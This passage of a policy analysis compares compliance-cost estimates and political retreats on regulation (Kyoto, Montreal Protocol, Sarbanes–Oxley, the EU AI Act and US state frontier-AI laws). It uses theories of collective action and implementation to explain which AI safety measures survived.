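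Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol comes closer to a breakdown over the cost of complying. Canada ratified the Protocol in 2002 with an emissions target of 6% below 1990 levels, but its emissions rose well above 1990 levels. In December 2011 its environment minister announced that Canada would withdraw, and said that staying in would cost about C$14 billion, mostly for credits from other countries. However, Canada's government had changed since ratification, and the new one had never liked the target.

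The Protocol continued without either country. It entered into force in 2005, and the countries that remained met their first-period limits, some by buying credits. A second round of limits, for 2013 to 2020, had fewer participants and became legally binding only on the day it ended.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and the cleaning of electronics. The US Senate approved it 83–0 the following March. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Every country in the UN eventually joined.

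The coalition formed while people still disagreed about the danger. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 but had not settled its cause when the treaty was signed. Industry had warned for years that replacing CFCs would be slow and expensive.

Replacing CFCs was easier than expected. Chemical companies developed substitutes once they were sure of a market, and some electronics makers found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. The US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of the cost per kilogram fell by roughly a third between 1988 and 1993, even though the required cut had grown from 50% to 100%.

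DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell the substitutes, and an international rule would stop rivals from undercutting it with ordinary CFCs. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which made staying out expensive.

Poorer countries had done little of the damage and couldn't easily afford new equipment. The 1990 agreement gave them extra time and created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the additional cost of switching. After holding out for such help, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

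Falling costs weren't the only reason support grew. By 1988 scientists had much stronger evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone, so supporters thought the danger was greater at the same time as the cost of acting on it was falling. Either change alone would have enlarged the coalition, and the history doesn't show how much each contributed. The Fund is clearer evidence that cost mattered, because it changed what a country had to pay without changing the scientific evidence.

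### How often cost forecasts are too high

The ozone case belongs to a larger literature on whether regulators predict costs correctly. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. For the rest, it was about right or the evidence was inconclusive.

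Legislators don't necessarily need to discount every estimate, even though half of the forecasts were too high. A rule's total cost is the cost of each unit of pollution removed multiplied by the number of units. For ordinary pollution and workplace rules, Harrington and colleagues found that regulators overestimated the cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it. The totals were too high mostly because the rules removed less pollution than expected. Either some firms didn't comply or there had been less pollution to remove in the first place.

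Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 1,000 tons of a pollutant at $500 a ton, but the rule removes only 600 tons at that price. The total cost is $300,000 instead of $500,000, but only because the rule removed less pollution, and the public gets 40% less of the benefit.

Regulators consistently overestimated the cost per unit of rules that used economic incentives, because tradable permits and similar schemes let companies find cheaper methods that officials had not foreseen.

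Later reviews found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. *Validating Regulatory Analysis*, a 2005 report by the White House budget office, covered 47 federal rules. Agencies had overestimated costs for about a third of them and underestimated costs for about a quarter. They had overestimated benefits more often than costs. Harrington returned to the subject in 2006 in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* and found no clear bias in the estimated ratio of benefits to costs.

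These samples are small and not random. Researchers have to find a rule interesting enough to study years later, and a forecast that went badly wrong may interest them more than one that was right. The evidence supports some scepticism about alarming forecasts, especially where companies can choose how to comply, but it gives no reason to assume that any particular forecast is too high.

### Why Sarbanes–Oxley cost more than expected

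Section 404 lacked the features that usually make cost forecasts too high. A pollution rule can cost less than expected because fewer firms than predicted need to change anything, but Section 404 required every listed company above the size threshold to pay an auditor, even if its controls were already sound. Companies also could not invent a cheaper substitute for an attestation, as DuPont could for a CFC.

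The amount of work was also open-ended. Auditors who tested too little risked a lawsuit and trouble with the oversight board, while their clients paid for any extra testing. Companies had their own reason to overspend. The law let them leave a weakness unfixed if they disclosed it, but few wanted to disclose one because that could frighten investors.

This problem outlasted the first year. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The oversight board replied that its standard hadn't changed since 2007. Both can be right, because inspectors may demand more proof under the same standard. However, Coates found that audit fees in general stayed nearly flat from 2012 to 2021 after adjusting for inflation.

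The contrast with the environmental studies is partly due to timing. Those studies usually measured costs after several years, when firms had learned how to comply, while the best-known Sarbanes–Oxley figure is for the first and most expensive year. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the attestation. That is below even the $590,000 companies had forecast in January 2004, though the two groups of companies differ.

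### How far the precedents apply to frontier AI

| Rule | Who must comply | How fast the subject changes | What officials can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404 | Thousands of listed companies | Over years | Audit fees and restatements, but not frauds prevented |
| EU deforestation law | Traders and producers of every size | Over growing seasons | Forest cover, by satellite |
| EU sustainability laws | Thousands of large companies | Over years | Some quantities, such as emissions, but much description |
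| Kyoto Protocol | Some three dozen countries, and through them millions of emitters | Over decades, as power stations wear out | Tons of greenhouse gas |
| Montreal Protocol | A small number of chemical producers, and many users | A few years to develop a substitute | Kilograms of each chemical |
| Frontier AI rules | Perhaps 5 to 15 companies, by the EU drafters' estimate | Over months | Computing used in training, but not risk |

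Frontier AI looks most like the CFC industry in its number of firms. Congress could quiet much of the anger over section 404 by exempting thousands of small companies that mattered little to the overall market. Frontier AI rules leave little room for a similar exemption because their thresholds already exclude small developers. If the remaining companies find a duty too expensive, legislators have to change it or exempt a company whose models they were worried about.

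The AI duties look more like section 404 than the ozone treaty, since they require companies to document their controls and, in Illinois and under the White House accord, to have an outsider check them. The accounting law is therefore a better guide to how costs might change. Without a settled standard, an AI auditor has the same reasons to keep testing as financial auditors had in 2004, unless the company that chooses the auditor presses it to do less.

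Financial auditors also had several years to get better at examining much the same controls. An AI developer that releases a model every four months gives its testers 15 rounds of practice in five years, so costs could fall faster. But a test designed for one model may be too easy for the next, and if a rule needs new tests every year, compliance may never become as cheap and routine as it did for section 404 after 2007.

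The hardest difference to overcome is that the effects of AI safety rules are difficult to measure. Scientists could track CFCs in the air and report within a few years that the treaty was working. If a rule against catastrophic misuse works, nothing happens, but that would also be the result if the danger had always been small. Researchers studying section 404 could at least compare companies just above and just below the size threshold, because the rule affected thousands of companies. Researchers studying an AI rule would have a dozen developers, most of them far above any threshold, and almost none to compare them with.

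## How large the costs were

The paperwork and testing that AI safety rules require probably cost the largest AI developers a few million dollars a year, or about 1% of revenue for the smallest of them. A small firm selling a single high-risk system could spend more on complying in its first year than it spent building the system. Both estimates are rough, because most published estimates count staff time and outside services but leave out the costs of delays, lost trade secrets and lawsuits.

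### The study behind the 17% figure

The most quoted number comes from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021. The European Commission paid for the study before it proposed the AI Act, and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried it out with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. For a hypothetical AI system worth €170,000, the researchers listed the tasks that the planned requirements would create, such as checking training data and testing accuracy. They estimated how many minutes each task would take, using a standard German government method. The tasks added up to about 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Another €5,500 for data and security testing and €12,800 for extra staff brought the total cost to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value.

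That figure assumes the company did none of these things already. Allowing for existing good practice reduced it to €18,629, or 11%. But most experts at a workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the 17% to about 31%, though higher wages would presumably also raise the cost of building the system.

The researchers separately estimated the cost of a quality management system, the set of documented procedures a company uses to check its own work. For a 100-person firm without one, setting up the system and getting one product certified would cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year. These numbers came largely from interviews with one expert on medical software at Philips. The researchers acknowledged that waiting for certification also costs money but didn't estimate how much. According to an analysis published by the UK government, they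 also left out market uncertainty and costs that companies pass on to consumers.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation (2021), part of an American think tank that Tech Monitor described as pro-industry, used the study to forecast that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the forecast had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. The forecast also ignored existing good practice. For €1 billion of AI spending, the Center's method gives a cost of €172 million, while the study's gives about €11 million.

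CEPS was less fair about another of the think tank's figures, €400,000 for a small firm. It suggested that the think tank had simply added two numbers, but the study had done the same sum and given €401,450 as the upper limit for a 100-person firm's first year. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* did exaggerate who would pay it, by applying the figure to a typical firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. The Act requires a quality management system only from the provider.

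Commission staff left the cost of quality management systems out of the official impact assessment. They said counting it would be "misleading" because most AI companies already had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The official maximum was therefore about €10,000 per AI system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases.

The larger estimates remained in use. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that a quality management system would take 40% of the average small or medium-sized firm's profit, assuming a turnover of €10 million. But 94% of such firms in the EU are microenterprises, with fewer than ten employees, so few can have a turnover near €10 million. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cited both the 17% and the €400,000. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE put the Act's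 cost at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article that called for delay. The 2021 study's upper estimate for 2025 was less than half that, about €1.5 billion including certification, if only the 10% of systems assumed to be high-risk had to comply.

### What the Omnibus was supposed to save

The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) sets out the five parts of the European Commission's forecast that the Digital Omnibus on AI would save €297 million to €433 million a year.

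| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €223 million |
| Delay high-risk rules until standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Simplify documents for mid-sized firms | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| End registration of exempted systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |
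| Move some supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials | €3.7 million, for public authorities |

At least half of the total came from the staff-training duty, and the estimate of €1,000 per company was little more than a guess. In a survey with 44 responses from companies that had pledged to comply early, 36% of those who answered the question put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented among the respondents. Parliament and the Council then kept a softer version of the duty, so the actual saving may be smaller.

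The 34% came from the same survey, which asked how much more compliance would cost without technical standards. About 60% of respondents gave a range, and the rest gave no figure. The average is 34% only if those who gave no figure count as zero. Without them it is about 57%, and the delay would save more, between €113 million and €340 million. The Commission acknowledged that there were no reliable calculations of the Act's costs because most of the Act did not yet apply.

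These numbers were also misquoted. Eunews (2025) attributed savings of at least €225 million a year to measures for smaller firms, such as simpler documentation, but nearly all of that sum came from the staff-training duty. The German AI Association supported the AI bill by citing savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives that figure as the forecast for the whole digital package. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" because other effects could outweigh them.

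### American estimates

Official analyses of state bills mostly estimate the state's own costs. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 projected costs to the state's Department of Justice in the low millions of dollars a year. StateScoop's *California's high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* described the same kind of estimate for state and local agencies under AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. These analyses help legislators plan the state budget, but they don't show what a developer will pay.

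Economists working for the state analyzed California's privacy regulations more fully. They estimated that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, at a cost of $6,768, and that changes to automated decision systems would cost another $21,874 to $32,810. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, noted that a small firm might have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would raise the cost of the 120 hours to $17,760.

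The closest federal estimate of compliance costs for frontier AI was for a reporting rule proposed under President Biden. The Commerce Department expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it, or about 333 hours each. Three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said this was far too low. The only competing dollar figure that Rinehart quotes, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, came from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company.

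Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also asked chatbots for estimates. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published in June 2025, gives their estimates of the time a frontier developer would spend complying with the RAISE Act: 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Even the highest figure is less than two full-time jobs. The estimates were for a version of the act that still required outside audits. Chatbots have no access to developers' time sheets, and Rinehart himself took the wide range as a sign of uncertainty.

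The most detailed estimate for frontier models is an older one, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which priced a strict draft of the AI Act that the European Parliament had backed. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated €644,000 for internal tests, €410,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. The total, about €1.4 million, was 0.07% of the developer's investment of nearly €2 billion. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted stricter rules, and its percentage understates the burden because the investment includes the full price of chips that could later train other models. The estimate also predates the Code of Practice, with its incident deadlines and six-monthly updates.

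### One large developer and one small firm

The budget below is for a hypothetical developer that spends $300 million training one frontier model in a year when its revenue is just over $500 million, the level at which the American state laws impose their heaviest duties. The training figure fits the estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that such training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The budget is deliberately generous and converts euros at the 2021 study's rate of €0.85 to the dollar.

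| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Tests and documentation, from The Future Society's estimate | $1.7 million |
| RAISE Act work, at 2,810 hours and $395 an hour, a market rate for contract engineers | $1.1 million |
| Outside audit, at the average first-year attestation fee under Sarbanes–Oxley | $1.3 million |
| Five people on call for incidents, at an assumed $500,000 each | $2.5 million |
| Total | $6.6 million |

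Some of these items overlap. The budget leaves out protecting the model from theft, which could cost far more, but a developer has its own reasons to guard something that cost $300 million to make.

The small firm has 50 employees, revenue of €5 million and one high-risk product, a hiring program that cost €170,000 to build. It has no quality management system. The 2021 study's upper estimate for one at a firm this size is €319,000 in the first year. About €88,000 of that is for outside audits and reviews, which the final Act doesn't require for hiring software. Without them, the estimate is €231,000, and the €29,000 for the other requirements brings the total to €260,000.

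| | Frontier developer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance in the first year | $6.6 million | €260,000 |
| Share of the cost of building the product | 2.2% | 153% |
| Share of revenue | 1.3% | 5.2% |

With a 10% profit margin, the small firm would lose about half its profit that year. Much of the work is the same whether a product earns €200,000 or €200 million, because someone has to write the procedures and keep the records. A quality management system costing €330,000 would take 0.08% of the developer's revenue but 6.6% of the small firm's. The cost would later fall to about €92,000 a year, and a second product would add much less than the first. A developer with $10 billion in revenue and the same $6.6 million budget would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on compliance.

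### Where paperwork can't explain the resistance

Small firms without a quality management system had a reasonable complaint about the cost of the high-risk rules. Administrative costs are too small to explain much of the resistance from frontier developers, so other costs are more plausible explanations.

One cost is delay. The imaginary developer earns about $41 million every 30 days. If a 30-day wait cost it a fifth of that, it would lose about $8 million, more than its whole compliance budget. Some companies showed that they cared about delay by asking the White House to cut a voluntary 90-day testing window to about 14 days.

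The risk of fines could also explain some of the resistance in Europe, where the developer could face a fine of €15 million, nearly three times its compliance budget. It explains less in the American states, because the developer would spend more on compliance in a year than the highest fines listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026): $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The threat was greater under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which had fines ten times as high as the final law's.

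The best evidence on disclosure is xAI's lawsuit over California's training-data summaries. The summary is short and quick to write, so xAI presumably objects to what the summary might reveal. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, more than 200 times the hypothetical developer's compliance budget, shows how much a dispute over training data can cost. But some executives may simply dislike regulation, in which case no cost estimate would predict their position.

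Early in the debate, few organisations mentioned costs. When the Commission consulted on its general AI plans in 2020, up to 84% of the 408 position papers it received did not explicitly mention them, according to the 2021 study. Even among businesses, the share was up to 74%. This doesn't prove that companies expected the rules to be cheap, since they had little basis for an estimate until they saw a draft law. The €31 billion forecast appeared about three months after the Commission published one.

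### Whether companies know their costs better

Companies can object that outside analysts don't see their contracts, engineering schedules or secrets. The Commission's figures on cybersecurity incidents support this objection. The Commission estimated that reporting one incident takes 12 hours of staff time and costs about €440, but it left out legal advice and computer tools. Small and medium-sized firms put the full cost at between €500 and €35,000.

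However, when the Commission asked companies about these costs in October 2025, they listed the expenses but couldn't put a number on them. Many of the companies in its AI survey couldn't say what missing standards would cost them. Businesses also have a reason to exaggerate costs when they are lobbying against a rule, though they can underestimate them too, as they did before Sarbanes–Oxley took effect.

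Companies' private knowledge is therefore more valuable for estimating some costs than others. An outsider can estimate the price of a five-person testing team fairly well. Only the developer knows which customers it would lose by waiting a month, or what a rival could learn from its safety documents, and it may be unable to prove either without revealing confidential information. Better evidence on administrative costs should now be available, because large developers have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026 and could publish the hours their staff have spent on it.

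## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the eleven AI cases, only Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice and the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules meet all three conditions for a breakdown. In six others, agreement shrank, but at least one condition is missing or doubtful. The cost of complying explains which parts of a rule disappeared better than it explains why any particular person or company backed away.

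| Case | Earlier support | Cost that became concrete | Who moved | Form of the retreat | What survived | Full test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and the EU Code | Seoul pledge | Deadlines, outside testing, files for a regulator | Meta | Refusal | The Code; Meta's duties under the AI Act | Yes |
| xAI and the Code's copyright chapter | None | Crawler rules, complaints procedure | xAI | Refusal | xAI's signature on the safety chapter | No |
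| Training-data disclosure in Britain | Ministers' consultation | Duty to tell owners which works a developer used | Ministers | Refusal | A government report | Partly |
| EU high-risk rules | Votes for the AI Act | Compliance without technical standards | Commission, Parliament, governments | Delay, some narrowing | Most duties, from December 2027 | Yes |
| Colorado's AI law | Legislature's vote, governor's signature | Duty of care, impact assessments | Legislature and governor | Delay, then narrower duties | Notice, explanation, human review | Partly |
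| New York's RAISE Act | Votes in both chambers | Release ban, fines of up to $30 million | Governor | Narrower duties | Safety plans, 72-hour reports | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | Committee vote of 10–0 | Audits, wider coverage | Legislators | Narrower scope | Safety frameworks, 15-day reports | Partly |
| White House testing window | Testing agreements | A wait of up to 90 days | President, unnamed companies | Shorter window | Voluntary window of up to 30 days | Partly |
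| Senate safety bill | Senators' wish for a law | Government testing, power to block | Negotiators | Stalled talks | Nothing yet | No |
| White House accord | Six signatures | Dates for hiring auditors and setting standards | Nobody | None, but voluntary instead of binding | All four commitments | No |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Its own written policy | Ground lost to rivals | Anthropic | Conditional promise instead of automatic pause | Risk reports, a narrower promise to delay | Partly |

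Colorado is only a partial case because the law legislators approved in 2024 already contained the duties they later removed. Under the EU's law, by contrast, companies needed later standards to learn what complying would cost, and those standards were missing.

The table includes only cases where somebody objected or a deal was in the news, so it is not a representative sample of AI rules. Illinois's SB 315, for example, is absent because there is no record of a supporter backing away from it. The eleven rows are also not fully independent, because New York's governor copied California's text and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic appear in several disputes.

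The record is least reliable on motives. People gave their reasons in public, where it is easier to defend a complaint about cost or unclear wording than a favour to donors or a dislike of regulation. Showing that an explanation fits a case therefore proves little, so it helps to look for cases where two explanations predict different things.

### Costs for a few, benefits for everyone

AI safety rules put most of their costs on a few companies and spread the benefits over everyone. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why this kind of imbalance favours the smaller group. A lobbying victory benefits every member of a group, even those who didn't help win it, so people in a large group tend to leave the work to others. In a small industry, a single firm may gain enough from a victory to pay for the lobbying itself. A big company facing a rule that affects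 only itself is in an even stronger position because it is a "group of one".

Olson also argued that single industries win tax loopholes and generous regulation, but that business has much less power over questions that divide the whole country, because other organised groups oppose it there.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by whether few or many people pay for it and whether few or many gain. He called it entrepreneurial politics when a few pay and many gain, client politics when many pay and a few gain, and interest group politics when both groups are small (DeLong 1982, *Models of Regulation*, a review of a book Wilson edited).

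The EU and three American states have frontier AI laws, although Olson's theory, taken to its conclusion, implies that the public will lose and there should be no such laws. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, sets out the argument as it applies to environmental law, where citizens' interest in clean air is always underrepresented because the costs fall on a few companies that are already organised.

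The theory explains the details of a law better than whether it passes. The industry got a higher revenue threshold in California, lower fines in New York and a shorter window in Washington, all narrow points that few voters were following. The industry did worse on a broad question when the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws.

Wilson also distinguished between adopting a policy and amending one, which fits New York well. According to Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, Wilson thought that governments adopt important new policies after dramatic events or shifts in opinion, which organised groups can rarely bring about alone. The RAISE Act passed the state Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Its opponents did much better over the next six months, when they had one governor to persuade.

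Copyright also fits Wilson's account. Developers and rightsholders are both organised, and Wilson predicted that such disputes would bring constant attempts to renegotiate and frequent appeals to the courts. The votes in the House of Lords and xAI's lawsuit match that prediction fairly well.

The Digital Omnibus fits Olson's theory badly. Under the theory, the 5 to 15 large developers covered by the EU's safety duties should have got relief, and the thousands of firms that sell or use hiring and credit software should have got much less. The EU did the reverse. Machinery makers, an organised industry, did get an exemption, but makers of lifts, toys and medical devices didn't get the same one.

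Gustavsson asks whether to measure costs against the existing law or against having no law, which makes the Omnibus even harder to classify. Compared with having no law, the AI Act makes companies pay for a public benefit. But if the baseline is the Act as passed, the Omnibus is client politics, because it benefits companies at the public's expense. Wilson expected industries in that position to avoid attention, but the chief executives of more than 40 companies signed a letter asking for a pause.

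The theory explains the Meta and Anthropic cases least well. Neither company needed to organise anyone, because a company can refuse a voluntary code or rewrite its own policy without lobbying.

DeLong relays another objection, from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will be distributed. AI companies didn't know this when they made their pledges in Seoul, before any regulator had written down what such promises would involve.

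### Agreement on words that were still open

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes two ways people can agree despite deep disagreement. They can accept an abstract phrase, such as freedom of speech, without agreeing on what it covers, or accept a particular practice without agreeing on the reasons for it.

In the Seoul pledge, companies agreed on the phrase "intolerable risk", but each could define it for itself. Such a phrase can keep a coalition together until someone has to apply it. The Code applied it by setting tiers and deadlines and having a regulator read the results, and Meta declined to sign.

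Other cases follow the same pattern. The AI Act required "sufficiently representative" data, and hundreds of experts then spent years arguing over standards that would define such phrases in practice. New York's legislature passed a bill banning releases that posed an "unreasonable risk", and Governor Hochul objected that it wasn't specific enough.

But Sunstein's original theory implies that more detail should make agreement easier, not harder. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) argues that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific, which they can often settle without resolving the larger dispute.

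Some of the AI cases produced specific terms that didn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous AI is. New York's 72-hour deadline survived a rewrite that removed the vaguer ban on risky releases. In December, the six companies in the White House accord accepted dates that the September text had lacked.

Anthropic's promise to pause doesn't fit the theory of open wording. Its central demand was clear from 2023, and the company dropped it because of what its rivals were doing rather than because a term had been defined. The dispute over the testing window partly fits the theory. Companies had agreed to test before release without specifying a period, so they disagreed about something the agreement left out rather than the meaning of a word.

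Detail broke agreements when it revealed an expensive duty but did no visible harm when the duty turned out to be cheap, so detail alone doesn't break agreements.

### Many approvals, each with a delay

A rule can also stall although hardly anyone opposes it. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky showed how in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. The programme had money and few enemies but achieved very little. Officials had to obtain numerous approvals from a variety of participants and keep agreements alive after reaching them, according to a passage that *The EDA in Oakland* quotes from the book. Pressman and Wildavsky called this the complexity of joint action. "The remarkable thing is that new programs work at all," they concluded, in a line quoted in ProfWork's *Can Implementation Work?*

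Their argument rests on simple probability. If a programme needs *n* separate approvals and each has a chance *p* of being granted, the chance of getting them all is *p*^*n*. When *p* is 95%, that chance is about 60% for ten approvals and 36% for twenty.

This is too gloomy if people can try again. With a second attempt, the chance of each approval rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of getting all ten rises to about 98%. But second attempts take time, so most of the efforts that would have failed are delayed instead.

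The high-risk rules followed this pattern closely. The standards bodies, the Commission and several governments all ran late, and none of them needed to oppose the rules to cause a delay. The delay then made complying more expensive, so cost was both a cause and a result of the trouble.

The theory also helps explain what happened to the Senate bill, which needed approval from several negotiators, a committee and both chambers. The accord needed only six executives and a president, who signed it in an afternoon.

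The number of approvals explains less about New York. Hochul's signature was one more approval, but she used it to change the contents of the bill. Meta's refusal, xAI's partial signature and Anthropic's new policy were each the decision of one company, so the number of approvals can't explain them. The Code had many contributors and came out late, but the duties it explains began on time because the law had already set their date.

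### A change in the politics

The remaining explanation is that politics and competition changed, and cost was only the stated reason. Between the Seoul summit and most of the retreats, European voters elected a more right-wing Parliament, Donald Trump returned to the White House, and Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones. Trump cited America's lead over China when he cancelled the signing in May 2026.

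Politics alone doesn't explain the breakdowns, because it should also have reduced support for cheap measures, and that support mostly held. Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety testing but later signed one of his own, and companies that fought over the number of days still endorsed tests. The EU kept the rules Washington had most reason to dislike, those for general-purpose models.

In New York, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act shortly after Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. States risked Justice Department lawsuits and reduced federal broadband funding, according to Andrews. Hochul could have vetoed the bill to please Washington, but she signed it and wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI",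 a post quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

Elections partly explain the European retreat, since many members who voted for the Omnibus had never voted for the AI Act. They also explain why federal law in America is hard to pass while a president opposes it.

Politics and cost are difficult to separate in these cases. A 90-day wait costs more when a Chinese competitor gets stronger, even if the text hasn't changed. Anthropic's retreat fits better here than under any other heading, because the change was in its rivals' position. Wilson warned, in a passage DeLong quotes, that a single explanation of regulation is about as useful as a single explanation of disease. The Omnibus alone needs at least two explanations, since the postponement came from late standards and the cuts came from a wish for lighter rules.

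### The case that nothing broke down

There is a good argument that these episodes are ordinary lawmaking and that most of them ended well. A first draft isn't an agreement, and opponents know that sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get. About 26 companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, although xAI signed only the chapter on safety. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024, but the state had a narrower law a year later, and New York and Illinois followed.

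Narrowing a bill can also be the best way to achieve its purpose. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, argues that a policy's chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses and by how much, so a sensible sponsor takes that chance into account. Suppose a strict bill would do 100 units of good and has a 20% chance of passing, while a narrower one would do 40 and has an 80% chance. The expected good is 20 units for the strict bill and 32 for the narrow one, so the sponsor should choose the strict bill only if its chance of passing is above 32%.

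Zeckhauser studied ten pieces of environmental legislation and found several ways of spreading the costs, including phasing in a rule and combining it with other legislation. Legislators have used both for AI rules. Illinois put off its audits until 2028, and the EU's postponement came in the same law as the ban on "nudifier" apps.

A requirement that one state drops can still be adopted by another. According to MultiState, New York's bill originally required third-party audits and California's expert group recommended them, but neither state adopted them. Illinois adopted them the following year.

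Bargaining also strengthened New York's law after the governor had weakened it. Route Fifty describes a stalemate in which Hochul treated her rewrite as a best offer that legislators couldn't accept, until their leaders won back some of the terms. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists protections that go beyond California's, including wider access to incident reports. The state's new AI office can also write further rules, which would not have been possible if the bill had failed.

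New York is still an awkward example for this argument, because the strict bill had already passed when sponsors narrowed it to win over only the governor. Its majorities were large enough to override a veto, though the state's legislature hardly ever does that.

### What the bargaining removed

Critics can reply that the parts that disappeared were the ones that could have stopped a dangerous release. California's vetoed bill and New York's June bill both banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic's old policy would have automatically halted the company's own work. The Senate draft included a power to block models, and it is still a draft. New York's ban was law for about three months but never took effect. Hochul had signed the June text before it was amended, so Orrick (2026) still listed the ban among the Act's requirements in January.

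These may also have been the most weakly drafted parts, since "unreasonable risk" is vague and a company could fairly ask how to comply. But any power to stop a release before it does harm depends on somebody's judgment about the future. Legislators could replace that judgment with a test score if a test reliably separated dangerous models from safe ones. Until such a test exists, a legislature that insists on precision will tend to end up with rules about documents.

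This reply is persuasive about the American states but not about Europe. The Commission can order a model off the EU market, and the Omnibus didn't change that power.

The American government could still stop a model, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. That power came from trade law and had no published safety standard or time limit. Legislators had excluded a power to block models from the safety laws, which left companies exposed to one with fewer rules.

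### What the surviving measures share

Some measures might have lasted because they imposed little burden, bound rivals equally, or left officials little to decide. The table compares eight measures on these three features. A "High" burden means that a measure could delay or prevent a release or halt the training of a new model.

| Measure | Cost to a large developer | Binds rivals | Officials' discretion | Outcome |
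|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks in state law | Low | Yes | Little | Kept |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Low | Yes | Little | Kept |
| White House accord | Low | Only signatories | None | Kept |
| EU safety duties for general-purpose models | Moderate | Yes | Considerable | Kept |
| Yearly outside audit | Moderate | Yes | Little | Dropped in California and New York, adopted in Illinois |
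| New York's release ban | High | Yes | Considerable | Dropped |
| 90-day testing window | High | No | Considerable | Cut to 30 days |
| Anthropic's automatic pause | High | No | None | Dropped |

Equal treatment of rivals doesn't explain which measures survived. New York's ban applied to every large developer in the state and did not survive, while the accord binds only six companies and still stands. Equal treatment may matter more for expensive measures, where a company that waits alone loses most. Limits on officials' discretion don't explain which measures survived either. The EU's duties survived although they leave the Commission a great deal to decide, and Anthropic's pause did not, although it involved no officials.

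The cost of complying, especially delay, does separate the measures by outcome. All three that could have delayed a model for long were dropped or cut. But anyone who fills in the cost column already knows the outcomes, which makes a good fit easier to find, and with only eight measures, reclassifying one would spoil the pattern.

The EU's duties are the most likely to be reclassified. They cost a large developer a moderate amount as long as the Commission is satisfied, but if the Commission ordered a model withdrawn, the developer would lose the whole European market. The Commission has never issued such an order, so no developer has had to decide whether to keep supporting the rules after receiving one.
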